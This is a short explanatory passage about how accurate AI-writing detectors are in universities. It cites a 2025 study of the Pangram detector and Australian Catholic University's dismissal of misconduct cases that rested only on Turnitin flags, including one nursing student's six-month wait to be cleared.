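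Newer detectors can make far fewer errors. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in 2025 that the best one they tested, Pangram, had false-alarm and miss rates near zero on medium and long passages. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, a flag would be strong evidence even if few students cheated. A university would still need to know that the rate holds for its own students, including those writing in a second language.

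Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. In October 2025, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the university had dismissed about a quarter of the previous year's misconduct referrals after investigating them. The university immediately dismissed any case in which the detector's verdict was the only evidence. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs.
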